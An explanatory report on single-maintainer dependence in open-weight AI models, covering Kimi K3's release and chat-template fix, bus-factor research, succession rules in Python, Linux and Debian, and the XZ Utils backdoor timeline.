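# Single-maintainer dependence in open-weight AI: who can patch, withdraw or update a released model

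## What an open-weight release contains and who looks after it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI publish models in this form, usually without the training data or full training code. People who download one can run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on.

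One organisation typically trains an open-weight model and issues every official version. Open-source software has long had a similar weakness. A program with millions of users may depend on one or two maintainers, the people who review changes and issue official versions. Software communities have responded with shared publishing rights, succession rules, foundations and paid maintenance. Whether those remedies suit AI models depends on what a release contains and who can change each part.

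### From training data to a running model

Kimi K3, a 2026 language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because outsiders have examined its release in unusual detail. Like other language models, it began with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns of language from massive amounts of text. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most resource-intensive stage. Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training, for instance with pairs of instructions and good answers. They also train the model to avoid harmful output at this stage. During training, developers save complete sets of weights, called checkpoints, and choose which one to publish.

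Before release, the developer makes nearly all the decisions about a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same model as K3, with far more computing power spent on post-training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut data on hacking before it released the weights. Outsiders can adjust the published weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, but almost none of them could rebuild the model from its data and code with the hacking data left in.

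A downloader gets a folder of files. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an earlier Moonshot release, lists 62 weight files, a licence, deployment guides, a chat template and a configuration file that records the model's structure. The chat template converts a conversation into the exact text format used in training, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The file is small, but a wrong template can make the model misread its input even when the weights are unchanged.

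Kimi K3 shipped without a standard chat template. Moonshot had put the formatting rules in a Python file, so programs that do not run the model's Python code could not use them. Within hours, Unsloth, which publishes converted copies of other developers' models, uploaded its own template. The developer of ChatLint, a template checker, compared that template with Moonshot's code on 1,176 test conversations in which the model had tools to call, and the output differed in every one. When two tools ran at once and finished in reverse order, Unsloth's template presented the clock tool's result to the model as the weather tool's result.

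The same developer then wrote a replacement and proposed it on Moonshot AI's own page for the model. The replacement matched the company's code on 24,000 randomly generated conversations. These figures come from the developer, who has a tool to promote, but another user tested the replacement independently. That user found that it crashed in llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models, and traced the crash to the name of one variable. After the variable was renamed, all 28 of the user's own tests passed, and the developer made the same change in the proposal.

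This exchange took place on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site from which most users download models). Anyone with an account there can propose a change to Moonshot's page, but only people with write access to Moonshot's account can accept it. The company that runs the hub also has powers over every page. Requiring approval can help keep out faulty changes. In another Hugging Face discussion of Kimi K3, a reviewer showed in a few lines of code that a proposed change to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, would stop chat formatting from working. Unsloth and anyone else who keeps a copy of the model can correct their own copy without asking Moonshot. A fault in a popular copy will spread to whatever people make from it.

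To run the model, a user also needs inference software, which loads the weights and produces answers. A different group maintains this software. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a recipe from one of the main open-source inference projects, calls for a special build of the software, at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips and an estimated 1,680 gigabytes of graphics memory. It also warns that K3 occasionally writes tool requests in a format that its own parser does not expect, and recommends that users check each request and try again if it fails. vLLM's maintainers can thus work around some faults in a model without changing its weights.

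Few people own such hardware, which is one reason for compressed copies. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and loses some accuracy. Compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and mergers of several models are all derivatives, meaning models made from another model's weights. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 allows anyone to copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. The licence offers no warranty, so it does not commit Moonshot to fixing anything.

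An operator may add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. A guard model has its own weights and its own publisher, who can improve it on a separate schedule. Anyone who runs the main model can leave the guard model out.

### How an open-source project works

A software project is built from source code, the text that programmers write and read. In an open-source project, the licence lets anyone use, change and share this code. A contributor records each change as a commit, which shows the altered lines, their author and usually a reason. Other people review the change, and a maintainer accepts or rejects it. The maintainers periodically publish the current code as an official release with a version number. Anyone who finds a fault can look for the line that causes it, correct that line and rebuild the program, often on an ordinary computer.

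The Kimi K3 template went through much of this process because a template is code. But a comparison of two checkpoints shows billions of changed weights, and no reviewer can tell from those numbers what the model will now do. Reviewing a proposed change to the weights therefore requires testing the model's behaviour, and the tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

The communities around models also differ from those around open-source software. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face which found that most work on models aimed to improve performance, whereas open-source maintenance consists mainly of bug fixes and new features. Users gathered around each new model and then left for the next, a pattern the researchers called "nomadic", and they asked for documentation and support more often than they contributed improvements. A software maintainer who steps down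 can sometimes hand over to someone who has contributed for several years, but most models probably have no such contributor.

### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call downloadable models "open source", but the Open Source AI Definition requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against it for the September 2026 edition of *The State of Open Source AI* and found that none supplied the required account of the data.

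Mozilla's presentation mixes two standards. The ten points it prints beside the result come from OSI's older definition for software, which covers matters such as redistribution and discrimination between users but not training data. The data requirement comes from OSI's AI definition. A model can therefore have a licence that OSI has approved for software and still not qualify as open-source AI.

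The sixteen do not cover the whole field. Mozilla itself points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes training datasets and tools alongside its OLMo models. But the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to the study *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

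What a release includes matters for maintenance as well as for the debate over the word "open". In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), OSI argues that when data and code are missing, everyone downstream inherits the original developer's decisions as defaults and may be unable to fully audit or secure the model. A complete release gives a successor a starting point, but the successor still needs the computers to work on it.

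### Who makes the decisions

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started with a list of 250 much-downloaded models, but it contained no community-driven projects, so they added several they already knew. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from these added projects. Because of this selection, the study shows what forms governance can take but is a poor guide to how common each one is. It also relies on developers' own accounts, and one of its four authors works at Hugging Face, which led two of the projects.

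The interviews revealed five kinds of governance. In single-company projects, such as Meta's Llama and Hugging Face's SmolLM, staff make the decisions and the company can ignore outsiders' requests. Single research institutes run OLMo and AI Singapore's SEA-LION; AI Singapore requires a contract for most outside contributions. Multi-organisation research projects divide the work among their members. In OpenGPT-X, a grant agreement fixed the roles of ten German research centres, universities and companies.

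Grassroots projects open the work to volunteers, and the study divides them by sponsor. Non-profits sponsor EleutherAI's Pythia and SpeakLeash's Polish-language Bielik. SpeakLeash's volunteers built data-collection tools and answered more than 60,000 survey questions on toxic language, while the founders kept the critical decisions about training. The leading case of company sponsorship is the BigScience Workshop, which produced the model BLOOM with over 1,000 volunteers from more than 250 organisations. Even there, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say and only Hugging Face employees dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, so not all of the volunteers could have trained the next version.

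EleutherAI's representative defended central control because thousands of users run the organisation's evaluation software in production, and a careless change could break their work. The representative also thought that BigScience's committees had taken up a lot of time. Anyone who proposes to spread authority over a model more widely has to address that objection.

### Whose models people download

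Downloads show how many people depend on these decisions. OSI reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, receive nearly half of all downloads there. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as independent developers and later Chinese companies gained.

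Among models created in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It publishes compressed copies of models trained by other developers, for use in a desktop application. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%, followed by comfy, another repackager, with 5.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen with 4.6%. Many users therefore get their copy from an intermediary, and a correction on the original developer's page will not reach them until the intermediary makes a new copy.

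According to more recent figures, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. UC Today reported these figures from an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey. They are hard to compare with those in the academic study, which counts at most one download per user, model and day. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use. For example, vLLM's automatic tests repeatedly download a small, old model that hardly anybody uses.

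Open-weight models are now a few months behind the capabilities of the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. The top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released a month earlier. It scored at a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The real gap may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the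 public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The public can download very capable systems whose upkeep rests largely with their developers, and upkeep brings in little money. OSI, drawing on Mozilla's data, puts open models at 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. A developer may run out of funds, turn to closed models or lose the few people who understand how it trained its last model. Copies already downloaded will remain, but who can then patch the model (correct a specific fault), withdraw it (end its official distribution or the permission to use it) or update it (issue a new version that users will accept as official)?

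## The bus factor: how it is measured and what happens when key developers leave

Software researchers use the bus factor, also called the truck factor, to measure how heavily a project depends on a few people. It is the smallest number of people whose loss would leave the project in serious trouble. The name refers to those people being hit by a bus, though most people leave for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example from 1994, when an employee of the US standards institute asked on a mailing list whether the programming language Python would survive if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

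The bus factor is similar to what businesses call key-person risk, the danger of losing an important executive or employee. Key-person risk is mostly financial, and a company can buy insurance to cover the loss while it hires a replacement. The bus factor concerns know-how that nobody else on the project has, so a famous founder who stopped working on the code years ago may not count towards it.

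A project with many contributors can still have a low bus factor. Backbone, a JavaScript library, had 248 developers when Avelino and colleagues examined it, but only six of them counted as authors of any file, and its bus factor was two. In another project, Sprockets, two people had made 95% of the commits, while 27 of the 61 developers had each changed a single line.

Researchers have interpreted the definition of the bus factor in two ways, which *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor* (Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues, 2026) calls criticality and redundancy. Criticality is the size of the smallest group whose departure would stall the project. Redundancy is the number of people who can leave without stalling it. If redundancy requires the project to survive the loss of any group of that size, it is always one less than criticality. But some versions instead count the largest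 group that could leave without stalling the project. By that measure, a project in which one person knows everything looks very safe, because everyone else could leave.

### How the calculation works

The method of Avelino and colleagues reads a project's commit history. It first discards outside libraries and merges the accounts of people who appear under several names. It then gives each developer a degree-of-authorship score (DOA) for each file:

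DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number made by everyone else. Because of the logarithm, the hundredth change by somebody else lowers the score much less than the first. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and has made ten changes to it, and Ben has made eight. Ana scores 5.33 and Ben 3.84. Ben's score is above 3.293 but only 72% of Ana's, so Ana is the sole author. If Ben makes a ninth change, his score rises to 4.00 and Ana's falls to 5.29. His score is then 76% of hers, so both count as authors.

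The second stage removes people. The algorithm takes away whoever is an author of the most files, checks how many files have no author left, and repeats this until more than half have none. The number of people removed is the bus factor. Here is a project with ten files and three developers:

| Files | Authors | After Ana leaves | After Ben leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ana | no author | no author |
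| 5–6 | Ana, Ben | Ben | no author |
| 7 | Ben | Ben | no author |
| 8 | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe | Chloe |
| 9–10 | Chloe | Chloe | Chloe |

Ana is removed first because she is an author of six files. That leaves four files without an author, too few to stop the calculation. Removing Ben next leaves seven of the ten files without an author, so the bus factor is two. If Ben had not been an author of files 5 and 6, removing Ana alone would have left six files without an author, and the bus factor would have been one.

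The halfway mark is an assumption. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 269 software engineers, most of whom thought a project gets into trouble before even 20% of its files have lost their authors. By that standard, Ana's departure would be enough to cause trouble. But *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) tried cut-offs from 10% to 100% and found that 50% agreed best with what developers said about their own projects.

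Removing the top author first is also a shortcut, and it may miss the smallest critical group. An exact search would have to try every combination of people. Ferreira and colleagues note that a project with 230 contributors has more than 113 million possible groups of four. They ran an older algorithm that tests every combination on 35 projects. After three days, it had finished for only one, which had 21 contributors. Piccolo and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large project.

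Piccolo and colleagues also show what a count of files or tasks can miss. They imagine a project with nine people and four tasks. One person works on all four tasks, and each task has two other people of its own. The usual measure gives a bus factor of seven, because seven people must leave before more than half the tasks have nobody. But if the person who links the tasks leaves, the project splits into four separate pairs. Piccolo and colleagues instead track how many tasks remain connected as people leave, and get a bus factor of 2.25. This seems closer to how a project would really fare, but the example is invented, and they tested the measure on changes to project structures, not on projects that had collapsed.

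All these methods need a record of who has worked on what, and a model's weights have no useful one. The commit that uploads a new checkpoint identifies whoever did the upload, not the people who chose the data or know why an earlier training run failed. Researchers can calculate a bus factor for vLLM or llama.cpp from public commits, but not for the models these programs run.

### Low numbers and unworried developers

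Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. They found a bus factor of one in 45 projects (34%) and two in another 42 (31%). The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had the highest bus factor, 57.

They then posted questions on the projects' public pages, asking developers whether losing the people named would mean trouble, and got usable answers for 62 projects. Of these, 39% agreed, 10% partly agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest gave no clear answer. Most of those who disagreed said that others could take over. A developer of IPython, a tool for interactive programming, pointed out that its key people were paid and that the project would hire replacements.

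These answers cast some doubt on the measure, but they aren't neutral evidence, because developers were answering in public and admitting that everything depended on two people might put off users. Some answers drew on experience, which is better evidence than opinion. The main author of Homebrew Cask, an installer for Mac applications, had already left, and a colleague reported that the project was not in trouble, thanks to thorough documentation and people ready to teach newcomers. PocketHub, an app that GitHub had released and later stopped maintaining, fared worse. One GitHub employee had been the author of 78% of its files, and by the time of the survey the project was almost inactive, with three people working on it part-time.

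Ferreira and colleagues checked the algorithm against developers' own figures for 35 projects and found it exactly right for 71%. It was right in all 20 cases where the true figure was one, but in only about 30% of those where it was between two and five. These results overstate its accuracy, because for 20 of the 35 projects the figure used as the correct answer was the algorithm's own estimate, which developers had earlier confirmed. If it matched those confirmed estimates, it was correct for only about five of the other 15.

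The result also depends on choices that have little to do with the developers, such as which files are counted and which formula is used. Homebrew, the package manager that Homebrew Cask extends, has thousands of short installation recipes from outside contributors. Its bus factor was 250 with the recipes included and two without them. Avelino and colleagues gave the web framework Ruby on Rails a bus factor of nine, and a decade later a different formula gave it 455. Rails had changed in the meantime, but surely not enough to explain the whole difference. A high bus factor is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe, though a very low one is still a reasonable warning to look more closely.

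### When all the key developers leave

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when key developers leave. The study began with the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages and removed those that were too young, had incomplete histories or were not really software. Of the 1,932 projects that remained, 57% had a bus factor of one and 25% had a bus factor of two. The proportion with a bus factor of one was higher than in the 2016 study, probably because the earlier sample had excluded the smallest projects.

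The researchers recalculated each project's key developers every year. They treated a developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. By this test, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once, most often within two years of starting. A project counted as surviving if it later gained a new key developer, and 128 of the 315 (41%) did. Nearly two-thirds of those 128 gained one in the first year after the loss.

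The definitions of departure and survival are both rough. About 18% of key developers had at some point stopped for more than a year and then come back, so some of the departures were long breaks. The 187 projects that "did not survive" had not necessarily stopped, since half of them received at least 126 further commits from people who never took charge. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one new key developer had arrived, so the project probably still depended on one person.

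Having more developers didn't help projects recover from the loss of their key people. Projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers when those people left, compared with 47 for projects that didn't. The difference is small and may reflect age, since the projects that recovered were also younger, but it gives no reason to expect that a long list of occasional contributors will produce a successor.

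Thirty-three of the new key developers answered a survey. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. A third wanted to contribute to open source, and 16% wanted to stop the project from dying. Friendly and active owners had helped, according to 41%. In about half the recoveries, the new key developers had all contributed to the project before the previous ones left, so the best candidates to take over a project may already be working on it.

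### Is the danger overstated?

Anyone is allowed to continue a project whose code is public, but 59% of the projects that lost their key developers had found no replacement, even though all of them were popular. Less visible projects may do worse, though this can't be determined from the study. One developer in the 2019 survey argued against worrying, on the grounds that people who need a feature will write it or continue the project from their own copy.

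A better objection is that some projects ought to end. Jabrayilzade and colleagues note that an abandoned project may be one that nobody needs any more. Avelino and colleagues looked for this in the descriptions of the 187 projects without successors and found only one described as complete. But people rarely update the description of a project they have left, so the true number could be much higher. Commits alone can't show how many of the 187 cases did harm.

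Ferreira and colleagues report an argument by other researchers that large projects cannot plausibly lose hundreds of key people at once, short of an event such as Google ending its funding for the Chrome browser. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, because nearly everyone who knows how to train a given model usually works for the same company, and a change of strategy could take the whole team off the model in a single day. CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that defines measures of open-source health, has a separate measure for such cases called the elephant factor, which is how many companies contribute half or more of the work. A typical open-weight model has an elephant factor of one, however many engineers the company has. People can also leave individually, as members of Alibaba's Qwen team did.

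Other simple indicators have limits too. Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software*, followed 38 projects, most of them scientific, for a year. They recorded licences, contribution guidelines, commits, response times, funding and staff. None of these separated long-lived projects from new ones. For instance, three projects that each made around 300 commits during the year dated from 2002, 2015 and 2019.

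The study's conclusion that no single indicator can predict whether a project will last goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Apart from one planned closure, no project failed during the year, so the study had no failures to predict, and it did not test the bus factor. It does give a good reason not to rank unrelated projects by one number, because a quiet project may be dying or may need little work, and finding out which requires asking its maintainers.

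### Knowledge, release authority and willingness

A project can lose three separate things when a key person leaves: knowledge of how the software works and why; release authority, meaning the accounts, keys and permissions needed to publish an official version; and someone willing to keep doing the work. The standard bus factor estimates only the knowledge, and only the part that can be inferred from commits.

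Commit history gives an incomplete picture of who knows the code. In the survey by Jabrayilzade and colleagues, engineers ranked code reviews second only to commits as a way to create and share knowledge, and also mentioned meetings and documentation. Three-quarters thought that knowledge fades with time, and their median estimate was that people forget half of what they know about a file after four months. Avelino and colleagues' formula gives old and new commits the same credit. It can also overlook people whose contribution is mainly social. One of the key developers of Symfony, a web framework, ranked only 22nd by number of commits but was good at drawing others into discussions.

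Developers can have the knowledge and the will to continue a project but lack the authority to release new versions. Ferreira and colleagues quote a 2016 message from FindBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. The other developers knew the software and wanted to continue, but they had tried for a year to reach the project's leader, by email and in public, and had heard nothing. They declared the project "in its current form" dead. In the 2019 survey, 19% of the new key developers named lack of access to the main repository as a barrier. That figure probably understates the problem, because the survey covered only people who had succeeded in taking over and so missed anyone who gave up for lack of access.

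The Kimi K3 chat template is a mild example from AI. An outside developer corrected it but still needed Moonshot AI to accept the change. Counting the people who understood the template would not have revealed this dependence.

Willing developers are also scarce. Lack of time was the most common barrier in the 2019 survey, at 26%, and only 13% of the new key developers said they were paid to contribute. A tired maintainer may hand authority to the first person who offers help. Most such offers are honest, but in the case of the compression tool XZ Utils, that person used the authority to plant a backdoor.

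A project with a high bus factor can still be vulnerable. Five engineers may understand a program while only one has a publishing account, or all five may have accounts but no time to work on it. Developers seem to think mostly about knowledge. When Avelino and colleagues asked them in 2015 what would soften the loss of key people, they mentioned documentation 36 times and shared repository permissions four times.

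### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and alter code with little supervision, might make it easier to replace the knowledge lost when a developer leaves. Jabrayilzade and colleagues heard of one project that needed up to six person-months to get back on track after a key engineer left, and of others where a team rewrote whole components. A newcomer with an agent could ask it to explain the old code, try a change and run the tests within an hour. This benefit is plausible, but the studies discussed below did not test it by comparing how newcomers handle an abandoned project with and without an agent.

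Generative AI makes the bus factor harder to measure because commits no longer show who understands the code. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, searched GitHub for files with links to ChatGPT conversations and found that, on average, developers had copied 39% of the generated code unchanged. They then simulated this habit in 24 well-known projects by removing credit for 39% of the lines added in between 10% and 50% of each developer's files. Of 120 recalculated bus factors, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two people.

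The direction of that result follows largely from the assumption that people learn less from code they paste. The simulation also had little effect on the bus factor of projects that were already fragile. The JavaScript framework Vue, for example, stayed at two throughout. The simulation does show that the measure is sensitive to who gets credit for AI-written code.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that the bus factor no longer measures knowledge at all. Writing code used to force a person to understand it, at least for a while. When an agent writes a module and a maintainer accepts it, the commit history looks the same whether the maintainer studied every line or none. Reweighting commits cannot recover the difference, so Wheeler wants tests of comprehension, such as asking developers to predict what a program will do or to find where a change belongs. The argument about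 individual commits is convincing, but Wheeler offers no new data for the much broader claim that authorship and understanding are now entirely unrelated, and many maintainers still read what they accept. Wheeler does propose a way to test the claim, predicting that projects with a healthy bus factor but poor comprehension scores will have more trouble dealing with serious faults.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people learn less with AI assistance. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers who had AI assistance while learning an unfamiliar Python library later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. This may matter less if the agent remains available to answer questions, but a maintainer still has to judge whether its answers are right, and people can misjudge what these tools do for them. Wheeler recounts an experiment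 by the research group METR in which experienced developers took about 19% longer with early-2025 tools but believed they had been roughly 20% faster. METR thinks the tools of early 2026 probably do speed developers up, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI.

So agents can probably help a successor get started, though they also make it harder to see whether anyone on the existing team understands the code. Their effect on people's willingness to maintain a project is also mixed. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), both core developers and occasional contributors mostly give agents tedious work such as documentation and testing. Since lack of time was the main barrier for people who took over abandoned projects, this help could persuade some to stay or to step in. But maintainers also have more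 to review. Wheeler cites industry data linking AI use to more proposed changes, longer reviews and a sharp rise in the share of changes that nobody reviewed. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* describes a slower danger, that agents could take over the small beginner tasks through which projects have traditionally found and trained their next maintainers.

Agents have changed release authority least. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* found that people still control what enters a project's main branch, the official line of its code, even when agents do the work. An owner could give an agent permission to publish, but the owner would still have to make that decision. If the only person with the password has disappeared, an agent may be able to write the fix users need but will have no legitimate way to release it under the project's name.

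## Sharing the authority to publish a release

When only one person can publish a project's official versions, the obvious remedy is to give other people the same power. Open-source communities do this by appointing co-maintainers, requiring a second person to approve changes, writing down how to choose a successor, or letting others publish a fix while the maintainer is away.

These reforms can work against each other. A co-maintainer with full publishing rights can keep a project going when its founder falls ill, but is also one more person an attacker could trick or impersonate. Requiring a second approval makes it harder for one person to do harm, but can delay an urgent fix if the approver is busy.

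### Co-maintainers and second reviewers

Finding a co-maintainer to share the original maintainer's duties is difficult, partly because the work is often unpaid. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* cites a 2024 poll of more than 400 maintainers, in which six in ten called themselves unpaid hobbyists and over a third had considered quitting. Martin Woodward of GitHub told IT Brew that maintainers encourage newcomers in the hope that a few will stay and perhaps take over.

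Listing more people as maintainers doesn't ensure that they will share the work. Debian, a Linux operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separately developed programs, strongly recommends co-maintainers for its most basic packages. But *Managing Packages*, a chapter of its developer guide, advises teams not to list every member as responsible for a package, because this "creates a false sense of good maintenance".

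Under a required-review rule, nobody can add a change to the main branch until someone other than its author has approved it. A project with one active maintainer can't follow this rule because nobody else can approve the maintainer's changes. The rule also covers only what reviewers see, so someone who builds the downloadable package alone can add something no reviewer has approved.

### Choosing a successor

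Python's users worried in 1994 about what would happen without Guido van Rossum. This became a practical problem in July 2018, when he stepped down as the language's "benevolent dictator for life". The core developers studied how other projects governed themselves, drafted several competing proposals and held a vote with 94 eligible voters. Five months after van Rossum stepped down, *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (Durbin, 2018) announced that the proposal for an elected steering council had won.

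Python's *PEP 13* (2018) sets out how the project is governed. The core team elects a five-member council after each feature release. The council can decide almost anything about the project except its own rules, which only a two-thirds vote of the core team can change. If a member can't be contacted for a month, the others may vote in a replacement. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and if a job change breaks this limit, someone must resign. Core developers who have contributed nothing substantial for two years can lose their voting rights and their access to the code. This probably helps security too, since an attacker could use a forgotten account with full access.

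Knowledge of the Linux kernel's code is spread among more than 100 maintainers, who each look after their own part. But its founder, Linus Torvalds, still normally takes the last step of merging their work into the official repository. Others have the skill to do this and did so for one release in 2018, but for over thirty years there was no written plan for who would take over permanently.

*Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the kernel's documentation, now sets out what happens if the people in charge of the official repository can't or won't continue. The organiser of the latest Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting, has 72 hours to open a discussion with everyone invited to it. The chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board is the backup organiser. The invitees and the board then meet as soon as possible, and within two weeks they must tell the wider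 community what happens next.

Dan Williams, a kernel maintainer at Intel, drafted the plan after the 2025 summit in Tokyo. In *Documentation*, the message that submitted it, Williams (2026) accurately called it "a plan for a plan", since it names no successor. It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* reports, however, that many expect the job to go to the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. The plan sets out who calls the meeting and who may attend. That is probably enough for a project with dozens of qualified candidates, but it would do little for one where nobody else understands the code.

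Other open-source projects have moved away from a single leader, as Python did. Debian began its move from a founder to annual elections in 1997, and the web framework Django replaced its single-leader model with a core team in 2014. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) looks for common features in such changes, using the first and latest versions of the written rules of 637 GitHub projects. In more than half of the projects, both versions dated from the same day, so the evidence of change comes from the other 279.

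The average number of different roles in the projects' rules rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of different kinds of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. More than half of each increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the greater length of later versions. Some of the new material covered oversight and relations with other projects. The balance between "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed. So projects tend to add duties gradually, and a dramatic handover like Python's may be unusual.

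The study examined what projects wrote down but did not test whether those with fuller rules coped better when a founder left. It also cites contrary evidence that the most successful self-hosted gaming communities gave their administrators even more power.

### Publishing a fix while the maintainer is away

Debian has a rule for absences too short to call for a successor. Each package has at least one maintainer, but other Debian developers may publish a new version, called a non-maintainer upload. The developer first announces the plan and posts the exact changes in Debian's bug tracker. The new version then normally waits in a queue before being published, so the maintainer has time to object, ask for more time or publish their own version. A version from the maintainer automatically cancels the queued one.

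The recommended delay depends on how serious the bug is and whether the maintainer has reacted. If a bug would block a Debian release, is more than a week old, and the maintainer has done nothing about it for a week, the fix needs no delay. If the maintainer has been active, the delay is two days. It is five days for a fix that also covers important but less serious bugs, and ten for anything else. Security fixes can go faster. A special version number marks the upload as someone else's work, and the uploader is responsible for any damage.

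A developer who wants to take over a neglected package permanently must follow a slower procedure, which Debian calls salvaging. The developer announces the plan publicly, and the current maintainer can stop the process with a single objection within 21 days. If nobody objects, the developer uploads a version, which is delayed by at least another seven days.

Debian had to spell this out because permission alone had not been enough. An earlier Debian proposal to clarify the rules reported that many developers avoided non-maintainer uploads, disagreed about what was allowed, and got angry comments from maintainers when they made them.

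Debian can allow non-maintainer uploads because it controls its own archive. Such an upload changes Debian's copy of a program but not the original project. On Hugging Face, an outsider could not have put the corrected Kimi K3 template on Moonshot AI's page, however long they waited.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, according to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin designed the tools' file format with others' help and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he lost control of it.

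In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, apparently harmless improvements. The following spring, complaints about delays appeared on the project's mailing list under two other names. One of the complainants, "Jigar Kumar", wrote in June 2022 that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. "Dennis Ens" offered sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The email addresses used for the complaints have been found almost nowhere else, so the identities were probably invented to put pressure on him.

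Jia Tan gained access gradually. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code directly and received bug reports alongside Collin. Collin built his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next one in March. That month Jia Tan arranged to receive reports from Google's automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 moved the project's web page to a site that Jia Tan could control. As The Intercept (2024) noted, a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval.

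On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in binary files that the project used for testing. Many such files had been there for years and, according to the project's own notes, had no more readable source, so nobody was likely to inspect new ones closely. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose downloadable package contained an altered build script that was missing from the public repository. Several legitimate scripts also appeared only in the package, so this alone wasn't suspicious. When Debian or Fedora built the software, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into a library that their remote-login program loaded. The attacker could then run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

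Both backdoored versions entered Debian through non-maintainer uploads. The changelog from Debian (2025) shows that the package's regular maintainer had last published a version in January 2019 and other developers had made every upload since. Nothing suggests that the developer who imported the two bad versions knew what was in them. On 25 March, "Hans Jansen", another name with no other known activity online, asked Debian to adopt the second version, and Debian did so two days later.

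The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor and alerted Debian privately on 28 March. By then it had reached Debian's testing version and a beta of Fedora. Debian's security team returned the package to an older version the same day. The team did not have to wait for the package's maintainer because Debian's rules allow non-maintainer uploads, which is also how the bad versions had got in.

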